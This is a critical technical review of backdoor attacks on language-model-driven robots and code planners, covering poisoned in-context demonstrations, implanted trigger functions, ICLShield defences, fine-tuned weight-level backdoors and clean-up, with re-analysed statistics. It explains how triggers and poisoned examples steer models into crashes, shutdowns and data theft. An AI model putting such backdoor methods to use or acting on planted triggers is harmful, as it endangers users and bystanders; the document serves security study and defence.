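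The rule a model learns from examples can also be narrower than the attacker intended. Xiang and colleagues put their trigger at the end of the question in their poisoned examples. When they moved it to the middle of a new question, the attack's success rate on the school mathematics problems fell to 6%, but the position made no difference on a set of true-or-false questions.

*BadCodePrompt* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to ordinary code generation. It puts the harmful code pattern in the example programs, so the pattern also appears in the program the user receives, whereas a contextual backdoor shows the user only a function call. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported an average success rate of up to 98.53% on GPT-4 over two benchmarks, with the code still doing what it was meant to do. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*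 (2026) uses an adapted BadChain as one of its comparison attacks.

### Why a model picks up the hidden rule

During in-context learning, a model continues the prompt in the way the examples make most likely, without checking whether the user wants the pattern they show. It follows a conditional pattern as it would any other. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *ICLShield* and built a defence on it. Three of its four authors also worked on the contextual backdoor study, so the explanation does not come from an independent group.

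Their "dual-learning hypothesis" is that the model draws two concepts from a poisoned prompt, the real task ($\theta_1$) and the attack ($\theta_2$). Its output is a mixture of the two:

$$P(y\mid S_t,x)=P(y\mid x,\theta_1)\,P(\theta_1\mid S_t,x)+P(y\mid x,\theta_2)\,P(\theta_2\mid S_t,x),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of demonstrations with the poisoned ones included. Suppose that the task concept always gives the right answer and that the attack concept always gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The outcome then depends on how much weight the model gives each concept. Ren and colleagues call the ratio of the two weights, $r = P(\theta_1\mid S_t)/P(\theta_2\mid S_t)$, the concept preference ratio, and derive an upper limit of $1/(r+1)$ on the probability that the attack succeeds.

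Bayes' rule breaks $r$ into three factors. For $m$ poisoned examples and $n$ clean ones,

$$r\;\propto\;\frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)}\cdot\left(\frac{P(y_t\mid\hat{x},\theta_1)}{P(y_t\mid\hat{x},\theta_2)}\right)^{m}\cdot\left(\frac{P(y_{gt}\mid x,\theta_1)}{P(y_{gt}\mid x,\theta_2)}\right)^{n}.$$

The first factor is how plausible each concept was before the model saw any examples. In the second, $\hat{x}$ is an input with the trigger and $y_t$ is the attacker's output. The task concept predicts that output poorly, so each poisoned example shrinks $r$. In the third, $x$ is a clean input and $y_{gt}$ is its correct output. Each clean example should increase $r$ or leave it unchanged.

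Invented numbers show how quickly this can tip over. Let the first factor be 50, let each poisoned example multiply $r$ by 0.2, and let each clean one multiply it by 1.5. With eight examples in the prompt:

| Poisoned examples out of eight | $r$ | Limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22.8 | 4% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95% |

The feedback-injection experiment by Sun and colleagues had a similarly steep curve. Many other explanations would produce such a curve, so the resemblance is only mild support for Ren and colleagues' explanation. Their own experiment is not much stronger evidence. They gave a small model, OPT-1.3B, either poisoned demonstrations or a written statement of the hidden rule and found similar distributions of outputs. So poisoned examples can act much like an explicit instruction, but the test does not show that the model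 holds two separate concepts.

The mathematics also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the weights on the two concepts are independent, but if those are the only two concepts, the weights add up to one, so a rise in one forces a fall in the other. In that case, $1/(r+1)$ is the average success rate over all inputs, and individual inputs can exceed it.

The third factor is also puzzling, because if the attack concept were a perfect conditional rule, "do the task normally unless the trigger appears", it would predict clean examples as well as the task concept does, and they would leave $r$ unchanged. Clean examples can help only if the model's version of the rule is imprecise enough to wrongly treat some clean inputs as triggered. Ren and colleagues argue that this happens most with inputs that resemble the trigger.

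The ICLShield defence follows from this. It adds clean examples to the prompt, half of them chosen because they resemble the poisoned demonstrations and half because the model already answers them with high confidence. Ren and colleagues tested it against ICLAttack and BadChain on classification, text generation and reasoning, and report an average cut in attack success of 29.14 percentage points. Two older defences, one that deletes odd-looking words and one that translates the input into another language and back, managed 3.47 and 3.06. Results on SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, varied widely by model:

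| Model | ASR without defence | ASR with ICLShield | CA without defence | CA with ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 92.2% | 36.0% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| OPT-66B | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% | 3.7% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

On OPT-66B, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 19 points, and three in four attacks still succeeded. Ren and colleagues report that it reduced attack success on the two commercial models by an average of 46%. This relative figure is correct, but it amounts to about three percentage points because the attack had hardly worked on those models without the defence.

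Most of the benefit seems to come from adding clean examples of any kind, and the rest from selecting them carefully. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, randomly chosen clean examples did 9.2 points worse than the full method, which implies that they cut the attack success rate from 92% to about 45%.

The low starting figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also qualify the claim in BadChain and BadCodePrompt that models with stronger reasoning are easier to attack in this way. ICLAttack, whose examples simply link a sentence to a label, nearly always fooled small open models but rarely fooled GPT-4o. BadChain, which adds a reasoning step, worked best on GPT-4. Stronger models may ignore a link that looks accidental but follow one that the examples spell out as a step. However, the two attacks were tested on different tasks, so this comparison cannot confirm that explanation.

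Ren and colleagues did not test their defence on programs or robots. When Liu and colleagues added up to eight clean examples to a prompt poisoned with their own optimised demonstrations, the attack success rate stayed above 80%, so the clean examples had a much smaller effect than one would expect from the film-review results.

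## How well has the attack worked in tests?

In simulation, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 82.5% to 92.5% of cases, depending on the system and task. It also succeeded in 57 of 60 runs on a small laboratory car and eight of ten on a full-size vehicle. These figures come from the 2024 version of the study. Obidov and colleagues cite a version published in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, whose figures may differ.

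### Simulated robots and image tasks

The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo and prompts with eight demonstrations, half of them poisoned. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results over three trigger words.

As described earlier, the attacker aimed to make the robot throw away the blue phone in ProgPrompt and to make the arm go for the wrong object in VoxPoser. The visual trigger in VoxPoser was the "helmet dog". The VoxPoser tests covered 13 tasks in RLBench, a simulator for robot arms. Each task involved either handling an object or moving one to a specified position.

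The VisProg tests covered four tasks. In NLVR and GQA (questions about a single image), the attack succeeded if the answer changed to "dog". In image editing and in Knowtag, the name-tagging task, it succeeded if the edit or tag was applied to the dog in the picture.

Nobody had previously attacked code-writing planners through their demonstrations, so there was no existing method to compare with. Liu and colleagues adapted three others:

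- **ICLAttack** is the film-review attack described earlier. They inserted its trigger phrase at random places in the example instructions and gave it the same malicious goal as their own attack.
- **Perplexity-based selection** comes from research on choosing good examples for ordinary prompts. It estimates how much each candidate example influences the model's output and keeps the best ones.
- **Multi-target** originally poisoned the training data of code models, with short tokens such as "cl" as triggers. Liu and colleagues moved the poison into the prompt.

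The table gives all the results as percentages. Each attack column has the attack success rate first and the False-ASR second.

| Task | Clean accuracy, no attack → contextual backdoor | Contextual backdoor | ICLAttack | Perplexity-based | Multi-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt (success rate) | 18 → 16 | 82.5 / 7.5 | 62.5 / 40.0 | 70.0 / 25.0 | 5.0 / 20.0 |
| VoxPoser | 66.7 → 63.3 | 83.3 / 6.7 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 46.7 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 10.0 |
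| VisProg: NLVR | 62.4 → 61.9 | 90.5 / 9.5 | 67.2 / 56.0 | 44.8 / 15.2 | 7.6 / 14.8 |
| VisProg: GQA | 50.5 → 48.8 | 86.6 / 7.1 | 70.1 / 24.9 | 56.7 / 6.3 | 9.3 / 8.5 |
| VisProg: image editing | 66.4 → 63.0 | 87.0 / 10.9 | 53.0 / 37.1 | 65.2 / 19.6 | 13.0 / 13.0 |
| VisProg: Knowtag | 77.6 → 76.8 | 92.5 / 9.4 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 56.6 / 18.9 | 13.7 / 11.6 |

Multi-target is a weak baseline. Its success rate never exceeded 14%, and on ProgPrompt and NLVR the model wrote compromised programs without the trigger word more often than the attack succeeded with it. It was designed for poisoning a training set and probably has little chance of working with four examples in a prompt.

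ICLAttack succeeded more than half the time on every task, but mostly because the model called the implanted function whether or not the trigger word was there. On Knowtag, it succeeded in 68.3% of cases with both triggers, but the model also wrote a compromised program for 59.8% of the instructions without a trigger word. This second rate, called the False-ASR, was much lower for the contextual backdoor, between 6.7% and 10.9%. Even at that rate, compromised programs written for ordinary requests give a developer who reads them more chances to question the call.

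### How large the lead is

Liu and colleagues overstate the contextual backdoor's lead over other methods in two places. On VoxPoser they report a margin of 36.6 points, but that is the gap to perplexity-based selection. The lead over ICLAttack, which did better on that test, is 16.6 points. For the image tasks they report a margin of at least 21.8 points, but on GQA the contextual backdoor beat ICLAttack by only 16.5. The 12.5-point margin they report for ProgPrompt is correct.

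They also write that the other methods significantly harmed ProgPrompt's normal performance. Their results don't support this, since all three baselines are within 0.03 of the contextual backdoor on every measure of clean accuracy. Their example is a chain-of-thought method that does not appear in the results, so the sentence may be left over from an earlier draft.

The number of trials matters for the smaller leads, but Liu and colleagues do not give it for most of the simulated tests. Every ASR and False-ASR for ProgPrompt is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 trials, and every VoxPoser figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30. These are only plausible minimums, because averaging over trigger words and seeds could hide a larger number.

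A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. It is more reliable than the usual textbook formula when there are few trials or the rate is close to 0 or 100%. If the ProgPrompt result was 33 successes out of 40, the interval is 68% to 91%. For perplexity-based selection, with 28 out of 40, it is 55% to 82%. On VoxPoser, 25 out of 30 gives 66% to 93%, and ICLAttack's 20 out of 30 gives 49% to 81%.

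On either robot planner, then, the contextual backdoor's lead in ASR over the best baseline could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because the contextual backdoor had the highest ASR on all six tasks. Its advantage over ICLAttack in False-ASR is also too large to be luck. On VoxPoser, that would be two compromised programs out of 30 for the contextual backdoor and 15 for ICLAttack.

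But the comparison was uneven, because Liu and colleagues optimised their own examples over 20 rounds but placed ICLAttack's trigger phrase at random. I therefore read the baseline results as evidence that careless poisoning is unreliable, not as a ranking of the best attacks available.

### Ordinary performance

Clean accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.4 points on VoxPoser and the four image tasks. Liu and colleagues give 3 points as the largest change on the image tasks, but image editing fell from 66.4% to 63.0%. This error is minor compared with the problem raised earlier, that the "no attack" scores for VisProg and ProgPrompt appear to come from the original papers, which used GPT-3.

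The test data may also have been different for two of the image tasks, image editing and Knowtag. Liu and colleagues describe building their own prompts and images for both. If they copied the "no attack" scores from Gupta and Kembhavi, who had their own test sets, the 3.4-point drop on image editing compares two models on different images. Testing both models on the same images could show a larger loss or a gain.

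ProgPrompt has a different weakness as a test of whether the attack leaves normal function intact. It rarely worked even without the attack, so it had little normal function to preserve. Its success rate was 0.18 without the attack and 0.16 with it. The share of executable steps fell from 0.68 to 0.66, and goal conditions recall fell from 0.42 to 0.39. These changes are small in absolute terms, but the drop in success rate is a loss of one success in nine.

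The attack can succeed 82.5% of the time on a robot that completes 18% of its tasks because it requires fewer things to go right. A household task succeeds only if every goal is met at the end, and a single wrong step can make it fail. The attack needs the robot to call `enter`, which it does whenever it goes into a room, and to find a phone on the coffee table. The hidden code then makes the robot throw the phone away, and the attack counts as a success even if the robot goes on to fail to bring the banana.

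This probably applies to other code-writing planners too. The attacker writes and tests the steps in the implanted function in advance, while the model has to work out the user's task from scratch each time. Poor planning by the model therefore protects the user only if the model also fails to call the implanted function.

### The small car

The first physical test used JetBot, an open-source wheeled robot built around a small Nvidia computer. Its motors and camera have Python interfaces, so a program written by GPT-3.5-turbo can control them directly. Liu and colleagues ran it on an indoor model road and tested three manoeuvres:

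- **Lane keeping.** The car drove along the lane at 1 km/h. The instruction was "Turn right and pass the traffic light slowly".
- **Following another car.** Two cars drove in line at 1 km/h, and the one behind, which had the compromised program, had to avoid hitting the one in front. The instruction was "Go straight and follow the forward car carefully".
- **Parking.** The car had to enter a parking space with a barrier gate. The instruction was "Park the car in the front parking slot gradually".

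The researchers ran each manoeuvre 20 times with the helmet dog beside the road and 20 times without it, for 120 runs in total. They placed the dog outside the lanes so it would not interfere with the car's normal vision. The full-size vehicle, described below, had ten runs under each condition. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's percentages, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

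| Test | Attack succeeded, dog present | Vehicle failed, no dog |
|---|---|---|
| Small car, lane keeping | 20 of 20 (84–100%) | 4 of 20 (8–42%) |
| Small car, following | 18 of 20 (70–97%) | 5 of 20 (11–47%) |
| Small car, parking | 19 of 20 (76–99%) | 5 of 20 (11–47%) |
| Full-size vehicle, stopping behind a box | 8 of 10 (49–94%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |

The small car was unreliable even when nothing set off the hidden code. It left its lane in 20% of runs, hit the car in front in 25%, and failed to park in 25%. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they distinguished attacks from ordinary failures when the dog was present. A car that drifts out of its lane by accident could look much like one that has turned towards the dog.

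This can't account for the result, though. Even if the car would have failed on its own just as often with the dog there, and every such failure was wrongly counted as a successful attack, the attack would still have succeeded in most of the other runs. In the test of following, excluding those failures would remove 25% of the runs, and the attack would have succeeded in 87% of the rest (65/75). The same calculation gives 93% for parking and 100% for lane keeping.

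The experiment cannot show whether the poisoning made the car worse at ordinary driving, because Liu and colleagues report no runs with a clean prompt for the three manoeuvres. Every instruction contained a trigger word, so even in the 60 runs without the dog, the car had a poisoned prompt and probably a compromised program. Those runs show how often the car failed when the hidden branch stayed inactive.

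A later table in the study, which compares trigger words, probably reuses the runs from the three manoeuvres above, so I would not use it to fill the gap or count it as a second confirmation. Liu and colleagues describe it as a test of lane keeping alone, but its success rates for "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" (100%, 95% and 90%) and its clean accuracies (80%, 75% and 75%) are the same as those from the three manoeuvres, which used those three words. It also has a clean accuracy of 76.7% for no trigger word, which is not a possible result of 20 runs but is the average of the three manoeuvres' clean accuracies.

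Each manoeuvre also had its own trigger word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word from that of the manoeuvre. The car-following test may have had the lowest success rate because "carefully" is a weaker trigger or because following a car is harder. The three intervals overlap, so the differences may also be due to chance.

### The full-size vehicle

The second physical test used a pre-release version of a commercial autonomous vehicle, on a drivable platform called PIXLOOP-Hooke. Liu and colleagues do not name the vendor because of a confidentiality agreement. They connected GPT-3.5-turbo to the vehicle themselves, through a link that matched phrases such as "go straight" and "stop" to the platform's drive and brake functions. Because the language model was not part of the original system, the test doesn't show that the vendor's product had this weakness.

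The vehicle drove in daylight on a closed road with a single yellow line down the middle and no other traffic. Its instruction was "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box". The boxes were cardboard and were placed beside the lane so that a collision would do no damage. The poisoning was done as in the small-car experiments.

The vehicle hit the boxes in eight of ten runs with the helmet dog in place and stopped correctly in all ten runs without it. The 80% collision rate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 49% to 94%, but the difference between the two conditions is much more certain. If the dog had no effect and eight of the 20 runs were going to end in a collision anyway, the chance that all eight would be among the ten runs with the dog is about 1 in 2,800.

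The vehicle's recordings show that its camera system identified the dog in eight of the ten runs, and the vehicle collided in exactly those eight. In the other two, the camera system missed the dog because of the dog's distance and angle. The two failures therefore came from the camera system rather than the generated program. This is the only test in the study that partly separates the two steps that ASR combines.

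In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half second. Liu and colleagues compare this with an average human reaction time of 2.5 seconds and conclude that a driver could not have stepped in, which seems right. They do not explain what made the vehicle brake. If a collision-avoidance system braked independently of the generated program, it detected the danger in three cases but acted too late, which would be useful to know for designing safeguards. They also do not give the vehicle's speed, which affects how much half a second of braking can achieve.

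The intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty that comes from repeating each test a limited number of times. Every run of a given test used the same instruction, in the same place, in daylight. Liu and colleagues do not state whether the model wrote a new program for each run. If they generated one program and ran it ten times, they tested the camera and the vehicle repeatedly but the language model only once. The true rate could fall outside the interval on a different road, in the dark or with a differently worded command.

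The two missed runs involved viewing angle and distance, which physical attacks commonly struggle with. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey from a separate group at Wuhan University, lists both among the conditions that a physical attack on a robot's perception must survive, along with lighting, obstruction and the robot's own movement. The vehicle tests meet one of the survey's recommendations by measuring what the robot did. The Wuhan group argue that studies which only check whether a model went along with a harmful request overestimate the physical risk, because many such plans cannot be carried out.

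### Shutdown, privacy, bias and delay

The results above all concern malicious behaviour, the first of the five attack modes. Liu and colleagues tested the other four more briefly.

The shutdown test used the small car again, with all three manoeuvres and 60 runs. The hidden code switched off the motors in 82% of runs (49 of 60, interval 70% to 89%), compared with 57 of 60 for malicious behaviour on the same car and manoeuvres. Switching off a motor is simpler than steering towards an object, so one would expect shutdown to succeed more often, and the study offers no explanation for the difference. If the set-up was identical, the gap shows that figures from a single series of runs can shift by ten points or more.

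The study reports a 90% success rate for privacy extraction, also on the small car. It does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

The biased-content attack succeeded in eight of ten cases on VisProg's tagging and editing tasks. With only ten cases, the interval is again 49% to 94%. Liu and colleagues also do not report how often the unaltered system left out the Black people in the same pictures. Image models can have such biases without any attacker, so some of the eight cases might have happened anyway.

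The availability attack, on image editing, had the largest sample of the four attacks, with 50 clean and 50 compromised cases. The average time per edit rose from 3.08 to 12.32 seconds, four times as long. The amount of computation rose from about 999 billion operations to about 23,000 billion, 23 times as much. A user would notice the extra nine seconds but might blame a slow server, and whoever pays for the hardware would bear most of the cost. The stated success rate is 85.6%, but 85.6% of 50 cases would be 42.8 cases, so the rate cannot be a share of those 50. Liu and colleagues do not define what counted as a success.

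Together with the crash tests, these results make it plausible that an attacker can change the backdoor's hidden purpose without redesigning the poisoned examples. But the known trial counts for the four modes, excluding the image-editing test, range from 10 to 60. Only two of the modes were tested on a physical robot.

### Has anyone repeated the tests?

No independent replication of the contextual backdoor seems to have been published. Three surveys from 2026 describe the attack, but none reports a new test of it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists it among backdoors in robot task planners. The robot security survey by Huang and colleagues lists attacks on the supply chain, attacks during training and attacks through in-context learning as the three main types of backdoor for robots controlled by language models, and uses the contextual backdoor study as an example of the last type.

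The Wuhan survey best shows how thin the evidence is. It collected 58 records, up to 15 August 2026, of attacks on robots and other physical agents that use large AI models. Only two concern the examples, memory or retrieved documents that a model reads alongside the user's instruction, while 29 concern cameras and other sensors. One of the two is the contextual backdoor study. The other is CrossInject, a different attack that slips untrusted material into an agent through several kinds of input. The survey does not claim to include every paper, and it warns that the number of papers on a topic reflects how much attention researchers give it, not how dangerous it is.

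The most similar result comes from Obidov and colleagues, who put a hidden rule in a robot controller's instructions. They used newer open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Gemma 3 27B). An attack counted as successful if the robot did not leave the room within four minutes, and the single failure mentioned earlier was one of 270 attack trials. Without the trigger, the robots left the room in 240 of 270 trials. The other 30 would have met the criterion for a successful attack, so the measure is slightly generous. The study did not test an unpoisoned controller for comparison.

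That experiment is evidence that a language model controlling a robot will act on a malicious condition in its prompt. A contextual backdoor also requires the model to infer that condition from examples, and the experiment is weaker evidence for this because Obidov and colleagues stated the rule outright.

Some parts of the original tests would be easier to repeat than others. ProgPrompt, VoxPoser and VisProg are published systems, and the JetBot is an open design. Liu and colleagues name the models, the number of examples and the poisoning ratio. They promised to release their code when the paper was published, and their project page has video recordings of the vehicle runs. The tests on the full-size vehicle would be the hardest to repeat, because its maker is secret and the link between the model and the vehicle was custom work. Another team could test a similar vehicle but could not check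 this particular result.

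## How does it differ from a backdoor trained into the model's weights?

An attacker creates a weight-level backdoor by training a model on examples that link a trigger to an output the attacker chose. This is usually done through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to one kind of task. The link is then stored in the model's parameters. A contextual backdoor doesn't change the parameters, so the text accompanying each request must supply the link again.

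| | Contextual backdoor | Weight-level backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Demonstrations in the prompt, and a function on the robot | The model's parameters, or a small file of added ones |
| Access needed | The demonstration pool and the robot's function library | A copy of the model or a fine-tuning service, and a way to get others to use the result |
| Cost | Repeated calls to a language model | Hundreds or thousands of training examples, and computing time |
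| Who is exposed | Users whose requests go out with the poisoned examples | Everyone who runs the altered model, whatever their prompt |
| What fires it | A word in the instruction, then an object that the robot's detector reports | A word, object or scene that the model has learned to react to |
| Where the evidence is | Readable text and code: the examples, the function, saved programs | Numbers in the model file, while the poisoned training data stays with the attacker |
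| How to remove it | Delete the examples, replace the function, check saved programs | Stop using the model, or train it further on clean data |

### Three attacks that alter the model

The most straightforward weight-level attack on a robot is in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, the paper discussed earlier for its failed attempt to poison only the model's reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to turn driving instructions into JSON commands for robots that run on ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. Developers often share these added parameters online in a compact file called an adapter.

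Their training data had about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, in which any instruction containing the phrase "robot car" led to a left turn. After training, an instruction for the robot car to move forward would make it turn left. Across the four models, the phrase caused a left turn in about 83% of attempts, and the robot still obeyed more than 93% of clean instructions. The researchers ran the tests in a simulator and on a small physical car, but do not give the number of trials.

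Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 to make decisions for cars and household robots from written descriptions of a scene. They call their attack BALD, and it comes in three versions with different triggers:

- **A word.** The attacker inserts a rare phrase into the model's input while the robot is running, which requires access to the running system.
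- **A scene.** The attacker arranges something in the world, such as a grey bin by the roadside, and needs no access to the system at that point.
- **A stored document.** The attacker hides the trigger phrase in an otherwise correct entry in the system's knowledge base, and the system retrieves that entry when it meets a similar situation.

The poisoned models made cars accelerate towards obstacles and robots put knives on beds. Jiao and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% for the word and document versions and 65% to 90% for the scene version.

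In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) attacked agents built on vision-language models. These agents take in camera images directly and choose one action at a time without writing a program. In one simulated home, the sight of a knife made the agent abandon its task, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In another simulator, the sight of a vase made the agent pick it up and drop it on the floor. These detours took nine steps on average. The attack succeeded in 59% to 81% of cases on two open models, depending on the model and the simulator.

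None of these attacks needs an implanted function, which is the hardest requirement of the contextual backdoor. The left turn and the knife on the sofa use actions the robot already has, and the poisoned model calls them at the wrong moment. The attacker can therefore do only what the robot's existing commands allow.

### Cost, access and reach

Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues justify poisoning the prompt partly by the expense of training large models. Expense is a good reason not to train a model from scratch, but it is a weaker reason not to fine-tune one, because a small team can afford to fine-tune on the amount of data these attacks used. The adapter attack needed about 800 short examples, and BEAT used 227 recorded runs, totaling 3,139 steps, for one of its two simulators.

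Commercial models are harder to attack, though fine-tuning services make it possible there too. Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o, and at first the attack never succeeded, even with one malicious step in the training data for every benign one. It worked only after they trained the model further on data with more of the moments when the trigger first appears, with success rates of 32.4% in one simulator and 55.8% in the other.

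So the difference in computing required is smaller than the papers on prompt poisoning suggest, and the larger difference is in access. A contextual attacker needs access to the victim's system, while a weight-level attacker can poison a model elsewhere and publish it. Jiao and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both assume an attacker who posts a model on a public site such as Hugging Face and relies on its good performance to attract users. This is realistic because poisoned fine-tuning can improve a model's performance. In one simulator, one of the open models in BEAT completed none of its household tasks before fine-tuning, 32% after fine-tuning on clean data alone, and 34% after the poisoned fine-tuning. A user comparing the two fine-tuned versions would have had a slight reason to prefer the poisoned one.

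A weight-level backdoor also persists when the model is used with prompts that the attacker has never seen. Zhan and colleagues had GPT reword a poisoned agent's standing instructions, as a developer might when adapting it to a new job. The agent recognised the trigger as accurately as before, and the attack success rate fell only from 77.9% to 65.9%. A contextual backdoor works only while the poisoned prompt is in use.

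Within a single product, a contextual attacker can still reach every customer if the attacker is the provider who writes all the prompts. Because the examples are only text, the provider could also send them with some customers' requests and not others, or remove them before an audit. An attacker who releases a model with a backdoor in its weights has no control over the copies people have downloaded.

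The weight-level attacks may be more reliable, but the evidence is thin. Jiao and colleagues report that their word and document attacks did much better than a baseline that poisoned the prompt at run time, but that baseline was not the contextual backdoor with its implanted function. Huang and colleagues also rank backdoors planted during training highest for activation, and those planted through examples highest for ease. Nobody has run the two kinds of attack on the same planner and tasks.

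### A learned trigger can blur

An attacker who trains a trigger into a model's weights has to teach the model to tell when the trigger is present and when it is absent. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and malicious runs, agents built on the two open models that Zhan and colleagues used often began the malicious routine in homes that contained no knife or vase, the trigger objects. To correct this, the researchers added a second stage of training on pairs of images that showed the same moment with and without the trigger object. This stage trained the model to prefer the malicious action when the object was present and the normal action when it was absent.

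| Model | Simulator | False triggering, one stage → two stages | Attack success, one stage → two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | OmniGibson | 7.0% → 0% | 47.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | ALFRED | 22.5% → 0% | 40.2% → 59.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | OmniGibson | 50.0% → 0% | 46.5% → 74.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | ALFRED | 81.3% → 0% | 69.0% → 80.8% |

The false-triggering rate counts runs in which the agent wrote in its reasoning that the trigger was present when it was not, so it may overstate how often the agent did harm. Jiao and colleagues also faced false triggering with their scene trigger, and added "boundary" scenes to the training data. These scenes differ slightly from the trigger scene and are paired with the correct decision.

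A contextual backdoor avoids this extra training because the implanted function relies on the robot's detector to recognize the dog. Any imprecision in recognizing the dog comes from that detector, which someone else has already trained and tested.

A contextual backdoor does have a learned association, but it is between the text trigger and the function call. That association is also imprecise, which is why the False-ASR in the main tests was never zero. The consequences are milder than in BEAT, because the hidden behaviour still needs the object, whereas an agent with an imprecise visual trigger has no second condition. Suppose that the model writes a compromised program for 10% of ordinary requests, and that the trigger object is present in 5% of the places where the robot works. If the two are independent, the hidden behaviour would run in only 0.5% of ordinary requests.

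BEAT's results offer some support for the idea that a separate detector makes a trigger more precise. In OmniGibson, the agent's images came with labelled boxes around the relevant objects, so part of the recognition was already done. ALFRED supplied no boxes, and one-stage training produced more false triggering there, both on the two open models and on GPT-4o (10.0% with boxes and 19.5% without). The simulators also differ in their tasks and available actions, so the boxes may not be the cause.

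A well-trained model can match the precision of a written condition, as the zeros in the table show. The contextual attacker gets that precision without the extra training, but the condition can refer only to things the robot's software can report. If the detector has no category for grey bins, the function cannot check for them, and if the owner later installs a detector without a "dog" category, the hidden branch will never run. A trained trigger could in principle be any situation the model can tell apart from others. Zhan and colleagues suggest arrangements of objects, or an event such as an apple falling, but they expect these to be much harder to train reliably.

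Both kinds of backdoor are limited by what the camera can detect. Zhan and colleagues attribute most of the failed attacks in ALFRED to the backdoor not activating, in part because the vase was small or partly hidden. In the full-size vehicle test, the only failures came when the camera system missed the dog.

### What is left after the poison is deleted

Deleting the poisoned demonstrations should restore the model completely because its weights never changed, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. Replacing the whole prompt with a clean one should work for the same reason. The poisoned examples may also lose their influence without being deleted. Huang and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether they keep working over a long conversation, where a growing amount of other text competes for the model's attention.

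Programs that the model wrote while the poisoned examples were present can stay compromised after the examples are removed. If a planner reruns stored code, as VoxPoser can, a program that calls `slow_down` will keep calling it, and the dog check will still run every time.

Suppose a robot has saved 100 programs, 20 of them for instructions that contained a trigger word. If the model wrote a compromised program for 90% of those 20 instructions and 8% of the other 80, about 24 of the saved programs would be compromised. Six of these would belong to instructions without a trigger word, so an investigator who searched for "slowly" and its synonyms would miss a quarter of the compromised programs. Searching for calls to the implanted function would find all 24.

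The backdoor could also persist in planners such as HELPER, which reuse their own saved programs as examples, even after the provider deletes every example the attacker supplied. A saved program that pairs "drive slowly to the gate" with a call to `slow_down` is a poisoned demonstration, although no attacker wrote it. If the planner picks examples by similarity, a new request to drive slowly would tend to retrieve these programs. Whether enough of them would reach one prompt to keep the attack going is untested.

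A model can also call the function without having seen a poisoned example. If `slow_down` remains on the list of actions that a planner such as ProgPrompt puts in its prompt, the model may well call it when a user asks for slow driving, because the name fits the request.

The clean-up should probably start with the function. The saved programs contain only its name, so replacing its body with harmless code fixes all of them at once. Deleting the function is riskier, because the saved programs would still call it and could stop with an error while the robot is moving. After replacing the code, the provider can remove the poisoned examples and the saved programs that imitate them. Attacks such as BadCodePrompt put the harmful lines in the generated program itself, so each saved program has to be found and repaired.

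A code-writing planner running on a model with a weight-level backdoor would also leave compromised programs behind. The agents in BEAT and the robot car would not, because their models issue each action or command as it is needed and nothing is stored for reuse, so replacing the model ends the attack on those systems.

It is less clear how hard it is to clean a backdoor out of a model's weights without replacing the model. Huang and colleagues write that backdoors planted in training are difficult to remove without costly retraining, but removal was easy in several experiments. A few rounds of clean training removed the small backdoors that Sun and colleagues planted, though not all of the larger ones. In BEAT, a few more training steps on clean data reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

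The two positions are compatible. Clean training works if the owner has the weights, suitable data and a reason to suspect the model, though Zhan and colleagues note that many users lack the computing power for it. A backdoor in a LoRA adapter can be removed without retraining. LoRA leaves the original parameters frozen, so a user who deletes a poisoned adapter gets the unchanged base model back but loses the skills the adapter added.

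### A trained backdoor that shows itself during in-context learning

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor in the model's weights, although its title suggests a contextual one. In its scenario, a provider poisons a model, and users then write their own clean examples for it. The model learns from those examples as it should, but gives the attacker's answer when the input contains the trigger.

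The researchers fine-tuned open models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The trigger was a single word picked at random from the model's vocabulary. Users can phrase a task in many ways, so a backdoor that works with only one phrasing is of little use to the attacker. The researchers therefore trained each model on one prompt format and tested it on 12 others. On the largest model, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of the 12. Results on the smaller models were less consistent.

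Prompts that gave higher accuracy on the ordinary task also gave higher attack success, and the most accurate prompt for each model had nearly the highest attack success rate. A developer who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate one would probably have strengthened the backdoor.

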